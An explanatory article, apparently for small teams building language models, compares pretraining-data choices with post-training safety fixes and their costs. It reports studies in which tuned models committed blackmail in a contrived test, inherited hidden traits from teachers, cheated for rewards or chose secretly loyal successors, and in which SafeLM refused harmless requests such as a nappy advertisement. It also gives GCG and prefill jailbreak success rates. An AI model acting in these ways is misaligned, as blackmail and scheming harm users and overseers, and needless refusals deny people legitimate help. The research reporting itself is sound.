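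That step is steering, also called inference-time intervention. The builder picks the heads whose probes work best (30 in this study) and shifts their activations away from the toxic direction each time the model writes a token. Steering changes no parameters, and the builder can adjust its strength. The team compared it with a prompt asking for respectful answers and with ordinary post-training. The toxicity scores below, from 0 to 100, come from two sets of prompts designed to provoke abuse. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so an increase after a correction is an unwanted side effect.

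| Pretraining data | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
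| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was clearly worse than the clean model before correction, but better when both received the same correction, whichever of these was used. Steering also raises the loss, and the 4chan model's advantage is less consistent when that increase is held equal. Medium steering of the 4chan model raises the loss about as much as strong steering of the clean one. At that level the 4chan model is less than half as toxic on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. The gain may be larger on ToxiGen because the team trained its probes on ToxiGen text. Strong steering gives the most striking scores, but its loss of 3.23 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely options,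 instead of 13 or 14.

The DPO rows matter more to most builders, because preference training changes the model itself and doesn't depend on anyone running special code. DPO cut the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 13.0 but hardly affected the clean model. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the 4chan model did only slightly better than the clean one, scoring 37.6 on ToxiGen compared with 39.3.

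With steering, toxicity was lowest when toxic text made up 10% of the training data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained on clean data. With DPO, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. The team warns that builders must find the right share for their own model by experiment.

A builder has good reasons not to copy the recipe. The result comes from one small model size, one extreme source and two runs per mixture. The 4chan models also trained on somewhat more text than the clean one. For the example model, a 10% share would be 55 billion tokens, about ten times as much 4chan text as the largest of these runs used. And a builder who publishes the model's weights can't make others apply the steering, so some users will get the more toxic version.

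The team also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. It succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Under strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%, respectively. With 200 requests per model, that 7.5-point gap could easily be chance.

The experiment better supports a more modest policy of leaving the unpleasant part of the web in the corpus and budgeting for preference training. Even that is an extrapolation, because the team compared clean text only with clean text plus 4chan, not with an ordinary unfiltered crawl.

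### What tuning costs

For a small team, post-training usually begins with a set of example answers, and *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) showed that a small set might be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and human judges rated its replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The team concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in. If so, it makes sense to pretrain on as much human writing as possible and correct the model's behaviour afterwards.

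The LIMA examples came to roughly 750,000 tokens, and the team trained on them 15 times. The same training would cost about $2 in compute for the example model. Paying people to write the examples would cost more. If a good answer takes half an hour to write and the writer earns $30 an hour, a thousand answers cost $15,000.

Most builders therefore have a stronger model write the answers. Developers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. A teacher with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, so writing 600 million tokens of answers would cost at least $330 at the price per operation used so far. If the teacher is a commercial service, the builder pays its fees instead.

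Preference training comes next. In DPO, the builder keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For each answer in a pair, the software works out how much more likely the model has become to give it than the copy is:

gain = log(probability under the model) − log(probability under the copy)

Training then minimises

−log σ(β × (gain on the better answer − gain on the worse answer))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour the better answer more than the copy does. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO doesn't require the model to write anything during training, which keeps it cheap. Each token takes 6N FLOPs for the training step and 2N for the copy.

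| Stage, for a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Data | FLOPs | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT in the style of LIMA | 1,000 examples, 15 passes | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | $2 |
| SFT on 600 million tokens | Several hundred thousand examples | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | $100 |
| The example's SFT | 2.15 million conversations | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | $670 |
| The example's DPO, at 1,500 tokens a pair | 270,000 pairs | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
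| The example's pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | $90,000 |

At these prices the builder could redo both tuning stages more than a hundred times for the cost of one pretraining run. But paying people even 50 cents per pair to compare 270,000 pairs would cost $135,000, more than the pretraining. Small teams therefore rely on public collections of judgments or have a model do the comparing, so it matters a great deal where those collections came from.

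There is also some evidence that supervised fine-tuning, the cheapest stage of training, matters most for safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* took two pretrained Gemini models, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions, which had gone through full training, including reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and cheating in programming tasks. A builder who can't afford reinforcement learning may therefore give up less safety than expected. The paper doesn't extend the finding beyond Gemini, and because the compared models had the same pretraining, it doesn't show that pretraining matters little.

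### Traits that come with the teacher

The plan to correct behaviour afterwards assumes that builders control what tuning teaches. The obvious method, looking through the examples and deleting those that show something unwanted, often fails.

Google DeepMind's follow-up post from June 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, looks for the reason by studying three behaviours of Gemini models. The first is date confusion, where the model doubts that the year is 2026. The second is expressing distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong. The third is blackmail, in a contrived test where the model discovers compromising information that would help it reach its goal.

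The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the tuning data of OLMo 3, a model without these habits, and compared several sets of answers to them. One set was OLMo's original data, written by two open models. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The model trained on Gemini's answers showed date confusion and committed blackmail, while the one trained on OLMo's original answers did little of either. The fine-tuned models' scores generally moved in the same direction as those of the models that wrote their answers. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Google's own to OLMo's, and which model had written the answers made little difference.

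The next experiment compared deleting answers with replacing them. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. When the researchers used Gemini's answers for these and OLMo's for the rest, the student picked up the date confusion. When they used OLMo's answers for these and Gemini's for the rest, the confusion went away. But when they deleted the 734 answers, as a builder who suspected they were the cause would naturally do, and kept Gemini's for the rest, the confusion stayed almost unchanged. The same happened with blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play.

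After an example is deleted, the student learns how to behave in that situation from the remaining examples, which came from the same teacher and may contain milder forms of the habit. They may also reflect a general character, including doubts about dates, that the student adopts. Replacing the answer does more because it shows the student another way to behave in that exact situation. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and can't yet say which explanation is right. They also think OLMo may abstain from blackmail only because it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity.

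Blackmail also spread more easily than date confusion. Using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts, most of them refusals of harmful requests, was enough to increase blackmail. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), altering a small part of the SFT and DPO data was also enough to induce each of the habits that the researchers deliberately planted. A filter that catches most of the bad examples may therefore achieve very little.

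Training data can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. Anthropic describes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a teacher model with some trait writes data on an unrelated subject, such as sequences of numbers. The researchers remove every reference to the trait, but a student model trained on the remaining data still acquires it. In an example from Scientific American, a student learns to like owls from lists of integers written by a teacher that likes them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML conference, warns that ordinary data auditing would miss the signal.

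The form of subliminal learning Anthropic demonstrated requires a student and teacher that start from the same initial model, so a builder can avoid it by using a teacher from another family, but this isn't complete protection. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, students from the Qwen and OLMo families picked up a Gemma model's hidden fondness for subjects such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan from its answers, despite heavy filtering. The text probably still carried faint associations with the subject. Google's student and teacher also had different starting points, so its researchers doubt that subliminal learning explains their results.

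So the choice of teacher matters more to a builder than cleaning the teacher's answers. Testing a candidate teacher for unwanted habits costs almost nothing compared with training. If a habit later shows up in the student, having a different model rewrite the relevant answers is more promising than deleting them, and costs very little for a few hundred prompts.

### Ranking examples by their effect

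Two other teams got better results from deleting examples. Both worked on a broader problem than Google's, which is that a model can become more likely to help with harmful requests after tuning on examples that look harmless. Both estimated how each example would affect the model instead of sorting the examples by topic.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, started from the observation that tuned models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They have simply become more compliant. The method looks for the examples that push a model furthest that way:

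1. Collect 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. Average the activations for each kind of answer. The difference between the averages is the compliance direction.
2. Find the layer at which the two kinds of answer are easiest to separate.
3. For each tuning example, measure how far its answer lies along the compliance direction at that layer, compared with where the model is when it finishes reading the prompt.
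4. Delete the 20% of examples with the largest shifts.

The team tested the ranking by tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a popular public collection. Before tuning, the model complied with 11% of harmful requests. It complied with 47% after tuning on the highest-ranked examples, 26% after tuning on random ones, and under 1% after tuning on the lowest-ranked. The team then tried the method as a filter on 10,000 examples. Tuning on all of them raised the attack success rate from 11% to 61.8%, but when the team first removed the riskiest fifth, it rose only to 32.5%. The scoring took half an hour on a single chip.

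The results were weaker with Dolly, a collection written by people. The rate for Llama 3 fell from 79% to 60%, but it had been under 13% before any tuning. More seriously, the team didn't measure how filtering affected the model's ability. The highest-ranked examples in Dolly were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, while the lowest-ranked were classification and extracting facts from a passage. Removing the highest-ranked examples may therefore remove much of what makes an assistant useful.

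Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, did measure ability. Their method uses the gradient of an example, which is the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. Using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, they computed gradients for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public tuning set, and for a separate collection of 43,469 unsafe answers. Then they deleted the fifth of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers. Full gradients would be far too large to store, so they used only the last four blocks of the model and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. The whole job took an hour on eight H100s, which costs about $37 at the list price.

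| Model and tuning data | Share removed | Attack success | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 61.8% → 32.5% | Not measured |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 79.0% → 60.0% | Not measured |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, Tulu 3 (Reddy and colleagues) | 20% | 47.7% → 37.0% | 19.8% → 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tulu 3 (Reddy and colleagues) | 20% | 38.0% → 30.3% | 15.3% → 15.8% |
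| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 (Reddy and colleagues) | 20% | 11.7% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 31.6% |

The teams used different attacks, so their rates aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues made harmful requests directly, while the figures from Reddy and colleagues are for the GCG attack. The ability column shows scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores for mathematics, coding and medicine also changed little, with some rising slightly and others falling slightly.

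Reddy and colleagues also tried the ordinary approach of having a language model rate how unsafe each example looks. Deleting the worst-rated fifth left Qwen's attack success rate almost unchanged at 47.3%. This fits Google's experience that sorting by visible content doesn't find the cause. On the 8-billion-parameter model, however, deleting a random fifth lowered the rate from 11.7% to 9.7%, so not all of the improvement at that size came from the filter.

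Deleting too many examples can undo the safety gained by filtering. With Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell steadily until the filter had removed 20% of the examples, but when it removed 40%, attack success was back up to 39%, slightly worse than with no filter. Apparently the filter had run out of harmful examples and begun to remove ones that supported safety.

The two methods flag different kinds of examples as risky, which makes it hard to turn them into advice for people who write examples by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that long, open-ended answers were the riskiest. Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove direct answers, such as short sums and simple programming tasks, as well as transcripts in which a program had crashed. It also removed about 40% of the examples in two collections meant to teach safe behaviour. The team suggests that direct answers may teach a model to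 comply at once, but stresses that it hasn't shown this. All but one of its members work only for Datology AI, a data curation company, though they have released the filtered data for anyone to use.

Neither team tested whether its ranking can detect habits inherited from a teacher, so the filters don't replace a careful choice of teacher. But the builder can afford to use them as well. Scoring a million examples and tuning the example model on the rest would cost less than $150, and an unfiltered run for comparison would cost another $100.

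## The case for writing the wanted behaviour into pretraining data

People who want to write behaviour into the pretraining data doubt that later corrections last. They think a model forms its habits during the first few hundred billion tokens of training, and that post-training hides those habits without replacing them. They also distrust filtering, because a model trained without any text about fraud or abuse hasn't learned how to respond to either. So they would keep these subjects in the corpus, but rewrite the bad pages and add new ones that show the wanted behaviour.

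*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites two reasons to think post-training is shallow. Safety tuning often changes only the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that doesn't open with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" may go on to answer a harmful request. Further tuning on harmless material can also weaken the model's safety. That should worry anyone who publishes a small model, because a school that tunes it on maths problems could make it less safe without meaning to.

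### Rewriting the harmful part of the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built the fullest version of this idea, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. Most of them were at Carnegie Mellon University, and two also worked for Datology AI.

The team first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two cheaper models then scored the pretraining text: a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier trained on the sample. The team used the higher of the two scores because it preferred flagging harmless pages to missing harmful ones. Such models can make strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team tried and rejected, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, because the article had jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation.

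What happened next depended on the score:

- Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
- For scores of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the page so that it kept the facts and explained the harm. It used 12 different prompts, for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, surrounded by the website's requests to log in and comment. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. These rewrites came to about 100 billion tokens.
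- Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, explains why and, where it can, suggests an alternative.
- The team then had Llama turn those dialogues into moral education texts, which make the same points in the form of articles and teaching material.

The team also tested a warning tag, a special token that it inserted at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages. The model learns to predict this tag like any other token, so a high probability of the tag can signal harmful text. While the model writes, a program called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half in which the tag is most likely and continues with the most probable text among the rest.

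Straight after pretraining, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. The models then received the same post-training, which included refusals, and afterwards complied with hardly any harmful requests. A builder who stopped testing at that stage would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference. The team then tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems, and tested them again.

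| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths tuning | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | About 8% | Not reported |

Training on only the safest pages made the model easier to misuse, which fits the result of the 4chan experiment. Each kind of added text then helped, without visibly reducing ability. Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and rewriting by 10.2, so the team's own figures don't support its claim that moral education produced the largest gain. Because the team added them one after another, a builder also can't tell from these figures how well moral education would work by itself.

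The drop from 20% to 8% depends on SafeBeam, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out. Still, the tags give some of the best evidence for starting in pretraining. When the team introduced them only in post-training, the attack success rate after maths tuning was about 30%, nearly four times the 8% figure.

Sam and colleagues, an overlapping team, then tested when to introduce the rewritten and added text. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the new text at the start, after 20% of training, or after 60%, with only safe text before that. With ordinary decoding, the models were safest before and after post-training when the new text started at 20% or 60%. After the maths tuning, starting at 0% or 20% worked best, and SafeBeam worked best with a start at 0%. Starting at 20% therefore looks sensible for a builder who can't count on users running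 SafeBeam. But a later start also meant less safety text in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

### SafeLM in other hands

A model that has read so many refusals might refuse too often. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. They report no loss of helpfulness in their results section but acknowledge a modest loss in their introduction.

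A clearer problem is that SafeLM refuses some harmless requests. In an outside test, *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave it 300 everyday requests and counted helpful answers to 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model of the same size. SafeLM declined to write a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, saying this would be culturally inappropriate, and refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored 13%, against 27% for the ordinary model. The two models also differed in other ways. SafeLM was trained on six times as much text, and a judge preferred its answers to a fixed set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model. The refusals may come partly from SafeLM's post-training data.

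*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on raw data and the other on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt than the unfiltered one by tuning on harmful answers, and much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples of an assistant complying. The paper concludes that filtering can keep precise knowledge out of a model but does little about an inclination to comply, which requires no special knowledge.

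This agrees with the second row of the table, but it isn't evidence for or against the rows below, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't test the models with rewritten pages, refusals or moral education. They did train their two models on a different kind of written data, answers that comply with harmful requests but get the details wrong, and found this largely ineffective. Adding synthetic text evidently doesn't always work, so a builder has to test what a particular kind of text does.

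Li and colleagues attacked the finished SafeLM by tuning it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It then complied with more than 75% of new harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when SafeBeam was running. So the added text may protect a model from careless users, but it does little to stop a determined attacker.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In the running example, Tice and colleagues wanted to change something more general than refusals. The web is full of stories and essays about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and the researchers suspected that it draws on those texts. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system.

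The test of this idea used the two-choice scenarios described earlier. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and another 1,503 based on a textbook.

For each question in the larger set, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the other option. The team wrote no documents for the textbook questions, to check whether what a model learned from the documents carried over to questions they didn't cover.

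One model received 5 billion tokens of good examples during pretraining and 500 million more in midtraining, about 1% of its text. A second received the same amount of bad examples. The team removed most text about AI from a third model's training data. Other versions received the added documents only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of extra pretraining, half of which repeated midtraining text. The table gives the share of bad choices. The last three columns are for models after identical post-training, and the team also instructed these models to be helpful, honest and harmless when they made the choices.

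| Text about AI | Before: main questions | Before: textbook | After: main questions | After: textbook | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% | 49% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% | 48% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% | 46% |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% | 49% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% | 45% |
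| Good examples in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% | 47% |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 47% |

Good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and they worked about as well on the textbook questions. After post-training, the gap between the first model and the one with good examples throughout was still 24 points. Removing the ordinary text about AI as well brought little further benefit, so a builder can skip that step. The team did the removal with a crude keyword blocklist, which flagged many documents wrongly in order to miss as few as possible, and they consider it probably unsuitable for real training runs.

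The good examples lowered average ability by 2 to 4 points. With examples throughout, most of the loss came from two tests, ARC-Easy and PIQA, whose scores each fell by 11 points. The team could afford only one run of each kind, so it can't say how much of the loss was due to chance.

The last two rows matter most to a builder on a small budget. Midtraining alone kept about four-fifths of the improvement after post-training, but only half without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Adding the documents at the very end kept over 90% with or without that instruction.

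That result fits poorly with the theory behind this view, that early habits are the ones that last. If that were so, the late documents should have worked worse, but before post-training they worked best. The effect of the bad examples is even stranger. A model trained on them from the start behaved better after post-training than one that had never seen them, much as the 4chan posts made later correction easier. The same kind of text at the end made the model worse. The team has no firm explanation. A builder can reasonably conclude that good examples should come before post-training, but not that they have to come early.

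Maths tuning had undone much of the ordinary model's safety in Maini and colleagues' experiment, so Tice and colleagues ran a similar check by tuning their models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. The well-behaved model kept roughly the scores it had after post-training, but so did the others. Harmless tuning may erode refusals more easily than it changes the choices a model makes in these scenarios.

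More thorough ordinary training might also have achieved much of the same effect. On the main questions, with the same instruction, the similarly sized OLMo 2 made the bad choice 7.7% of the time and OLMo 3 13.3% of the time. Both did far better on the ability tests. The comparison is loose because these models' training differed throughout, but it is still unclear whether the documents would add much to a stronger training recipe.

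### From multiple choice to conduct

All these figures come from models choosing between A and B, which may not predict how they act. A person who picks the honest answer on a form may still lie at work, and a language model may be even less consistent, since it may have learned only what documents report about AIs. This objection has some force here because the documents describe situations much like those in the questions, and Claude wrote the textbook questions in the same format and on overlapping subjects. Long stories about kind and steadfast AIs, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, worked much less well when the team tried them instead.

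A model that guessed at random would make bad choices 50% of the time, so the first model's 44.7% is weak evidence that web text gives a model bad intentions. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position. But guessing can't explain rates of 9% or 73.5%, so the added documents clearly changed the answers.

Tice and colleagues checked the questions by giving them to GPT-5.2 under two instructions. It chose the wrong answer less than 1% of the time under the normal instruction and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the right answers are obvious, but a dishonest system could recognise them as easily as an honest one.

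In the other, more informative check, the team tuned its models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Earlier work had found that such tuning can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. It did so here too, and the models' scores on the two-choice questions got worse along with their written answers, so the questions can detect at least one kind of bad behaviour. But the model that had been trained on good examples was no better protected than the others. After tuning on the financial advice, it answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

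Richer tests have given mixed results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which documents claiming that language models often cheat to earn rewards made a model cheat more, while documents claiming the opposite made it cheat less. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which documents about an AI's principles improved its behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, even after reinforcement learning. In another study it cites, the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and there was no clear improvement in realistic conversations and tasks. Tice and colleagues used neither reinforcement learning nor training in long reasoning, so the last study matters to anyone who plans to use either.

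For now, a builder should treat the fall from 34% to 9% as promising and test the finished assistant on the work it will actually do.

### Teaching a model to check itself

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfectly rewritten corpus wouldn't be enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. A leaflet's warning that two drugs together cause heart failure protects patients, but a model can also learn from it how to cause heart failure.

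To test this, they invented a small medical world of drugs and effects and trained models of 135 million parameters on text about it. They removed every text that went from a harmful effect back to the drug that causes it. The models could still be made to answer questions about which drug causes a harmful effect 31% of the time when the attacker supplied the first word of the reply, and 43% of the time after harmless tuning. Rewriting those texts as warnings instead of removing them raised these rates to 43% and 62%. Removing all mention of harmful effects almost eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

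Their alternative is to insert short safety reflections into the pretraining text. Software cuts each document into pieces of up to 100 words, and a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier judges each piece "safe" or "unsafe" and names the type of harm if there is one. The software adds this verdict after the piece, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it also adds a marker that ends the text. A model trained this way learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. The post-training examples contain the same reflections. Unlike SafeLM's tags, the verdicts always follow the passage they describe, and the model needs no special decoding program. In the invented world, this method cut the two attack rates to 8% and 2% without hurting accuracy.

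The models in the main experiment had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests under two attacks. One is GCG, tested on two sets of requests. The other is a simple trick in which the attacker writes the first 20 characters of the answer.

| Where the reflections appear | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 | First characters supplied |
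|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 60% | 22% | 65% |
| Post-training only | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| Both | 2% | 3% | 7% |

General ability hardly changed, and the model with reflections in both stages refused fewer everyday requests than the ordinary model. But reflections in pretraining had no effect unless post-training continued them, and reflections in post-training alone produced most of the gain for a tiny part of the cost. Adding them to pretraining as well produced the rest of the gain and made the model more resistant to deliberate tuning on harmful examples.

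Even that resistance depends on two measures that a builder can't enforce after publishing the weights. In the tuning tests, the team mixed about 30 of its own examples into the user's data and made every answer begin with a reflection. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 21% after harmless tuning and from 7% to 80% after harmful tuning.

### What the writing costs

At two operations per parameter for each token, SafeLM's 100 billion rewritten tokens, from a writer with 8 billion parameters, took at least

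2 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs

Training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens takes 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, so writing the text added at least a quarter to the cost of the training run. At the price per operation used so far, that is $6,300 on top of $24,000. The true figure is higher, partly because the model that writes the text also has to process the original pages.

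Scoring may have used even more compute. If the 7-billion-parameter judge processed 600 billion tokens, it used 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than training did. A small team would do better to use only the small classifier, which Maini and colleagues have released along with the rewritten pages, the dialogues and the moral education texts. Using their data also avoids most of the compute needed to generate the text.

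The running example is a larger model, so the same writing takes a smaller share of its budget. Adding 5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI takes even less. An 8-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to write them, about a third of one percent of the example's training compute. Tice and colleagues paid commercial services about $500 per billion tokens, and the table uses that rate for their method.

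| Addition to the $90,000 run | Preparing the text | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion rewritten tokens in place of other text | $6,300 | None |
| 5 billion tokens of good examples | $2,500 | $820 |
| 500 million tokens of good examples, in a final billion tokens | $250 | $160 |
| Safety reflections throughout | $2,600 | About $2,700 |

The rewriting row leaves out scoring, and the last row assumes that a reflection takes four tokens.

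Late insertion also weakens the argument that pretraining should be left alone because mistakes there cost $90,000 to undo. A builder who keeps a copy of the model from before the final billion tokens can write new documents, train on them and repeat the post-training for about $1,200. The method also works on an existing base model, so a team that can't afford pretraining could still try it.

Checking the documents by hand costs more than producing them, even if the builder checks only one in a thousand. At the average length in the study, 5 billion tokens is nearly 7 million documents. At two minutes per document and $30 an hour, checking that sample would cost about $6,800, twice what the builder pays to write all the documents and train on them.

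## The case for choosing sources by permission first

People who hold the views described so far assume that the builder is allowed to use the text. People who put permission first start with text that its owners have licensed or released, accept however much of it there is, and only then filter, mix and tune.

Part of their argument is moral. Writing takes work, and few of the people who wrote the web agreed to help build a machine that may compete with them. Many now object, and Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, point to a sharp rise since mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers.

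Legal risk is also a cost, and it is hard to reduce after training because nobody can cleanly delete a publisher's articles from a model's parameters. A builder who loses the right to use those articles may have to pay for pretraining again, on top of any damages.

Permission also makes a corpus easier to inspect. A team with no rights to its text can't safely publish it, and copyright complaints have led to takedowns of public datasets such as the Pile. Outsiders can search a published corpus for leaked test questions, see whose writing it leaves out, and check what the model has memorised.

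### What text costs

Two of the people who led the Common Pile project had earlier tried to put a price on the work behind training data. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, asked what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch. They wanted an estimate that nobody could call too high, so they assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, with no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries:

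cost = words ÷ 1,800 × $3.85

The paper assumes a writing speed that would have produced the paper itself in about two hours, though it took considerably longer. Even at that speed, it puts the cost of the data at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. For the example model, 550 billion tokens is about 412 billion words. Writing them would take 229 million hours and cost $880 million, nearly 10,000 times the $90,000 price of the training run. The ratio is so high partly because that price covers only chip rental for a fairly small model.

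These figures measure the labour in the text, not what its authors could charge. Most people who post a recipe or a bug report would have done so anyway, and might accept very little for a licence. Careful writing costs far more than the formula allows. The formula values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. The estimate shows that nobody can commission a pretraining corpus, but not what a fair payment would be.

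A builder has roughly six ways to get text:

| Source | Price per billion tokens | Volume | Legal exposure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free crawl | None | 240 trillion tokens | Depends on unsettled law | Widest |
| Ready-made open corpora | None | 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb | Much the same as the crawl | Whatever earlier filters kept |
| Openly licensed text | None | 8 terabytes in the Common Pile | Low, apart from wrongly labelled works | Good for science, law and code, poor for everyday life |
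| Paid licences | Negotiated | Whatever the seller owns | Low, if the contract covers training | Narrow |
| Commissioned writing | $1.6 million or more | 56 million tokens for $90,000 | Low | Whatever the builder orders |
| Synthetic text | About $60 to $500 | Almost unlimited | Unsettled | Whatever the writing model knows |

Ready-made corpora save a small team months of work, but the team also inherits the choices of whoever filtered them. An open licence on such a corpus may not cover the text inside it. FineWeb's ODC-By licence, for example, covers the collection as a database but not the individual pages, whose copyright still belongs to the people who wrote them.

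The low price for synthetic text assumes the builder runs an 8-billion-parameter model on rented chips, and the high price is what Tice and colleagues paid commercial services. Kandpal and colleagues consider it legally unresolved whether anyone can freely license text from a model trained on unlicensed work, and they left such text out of the Common Pile.

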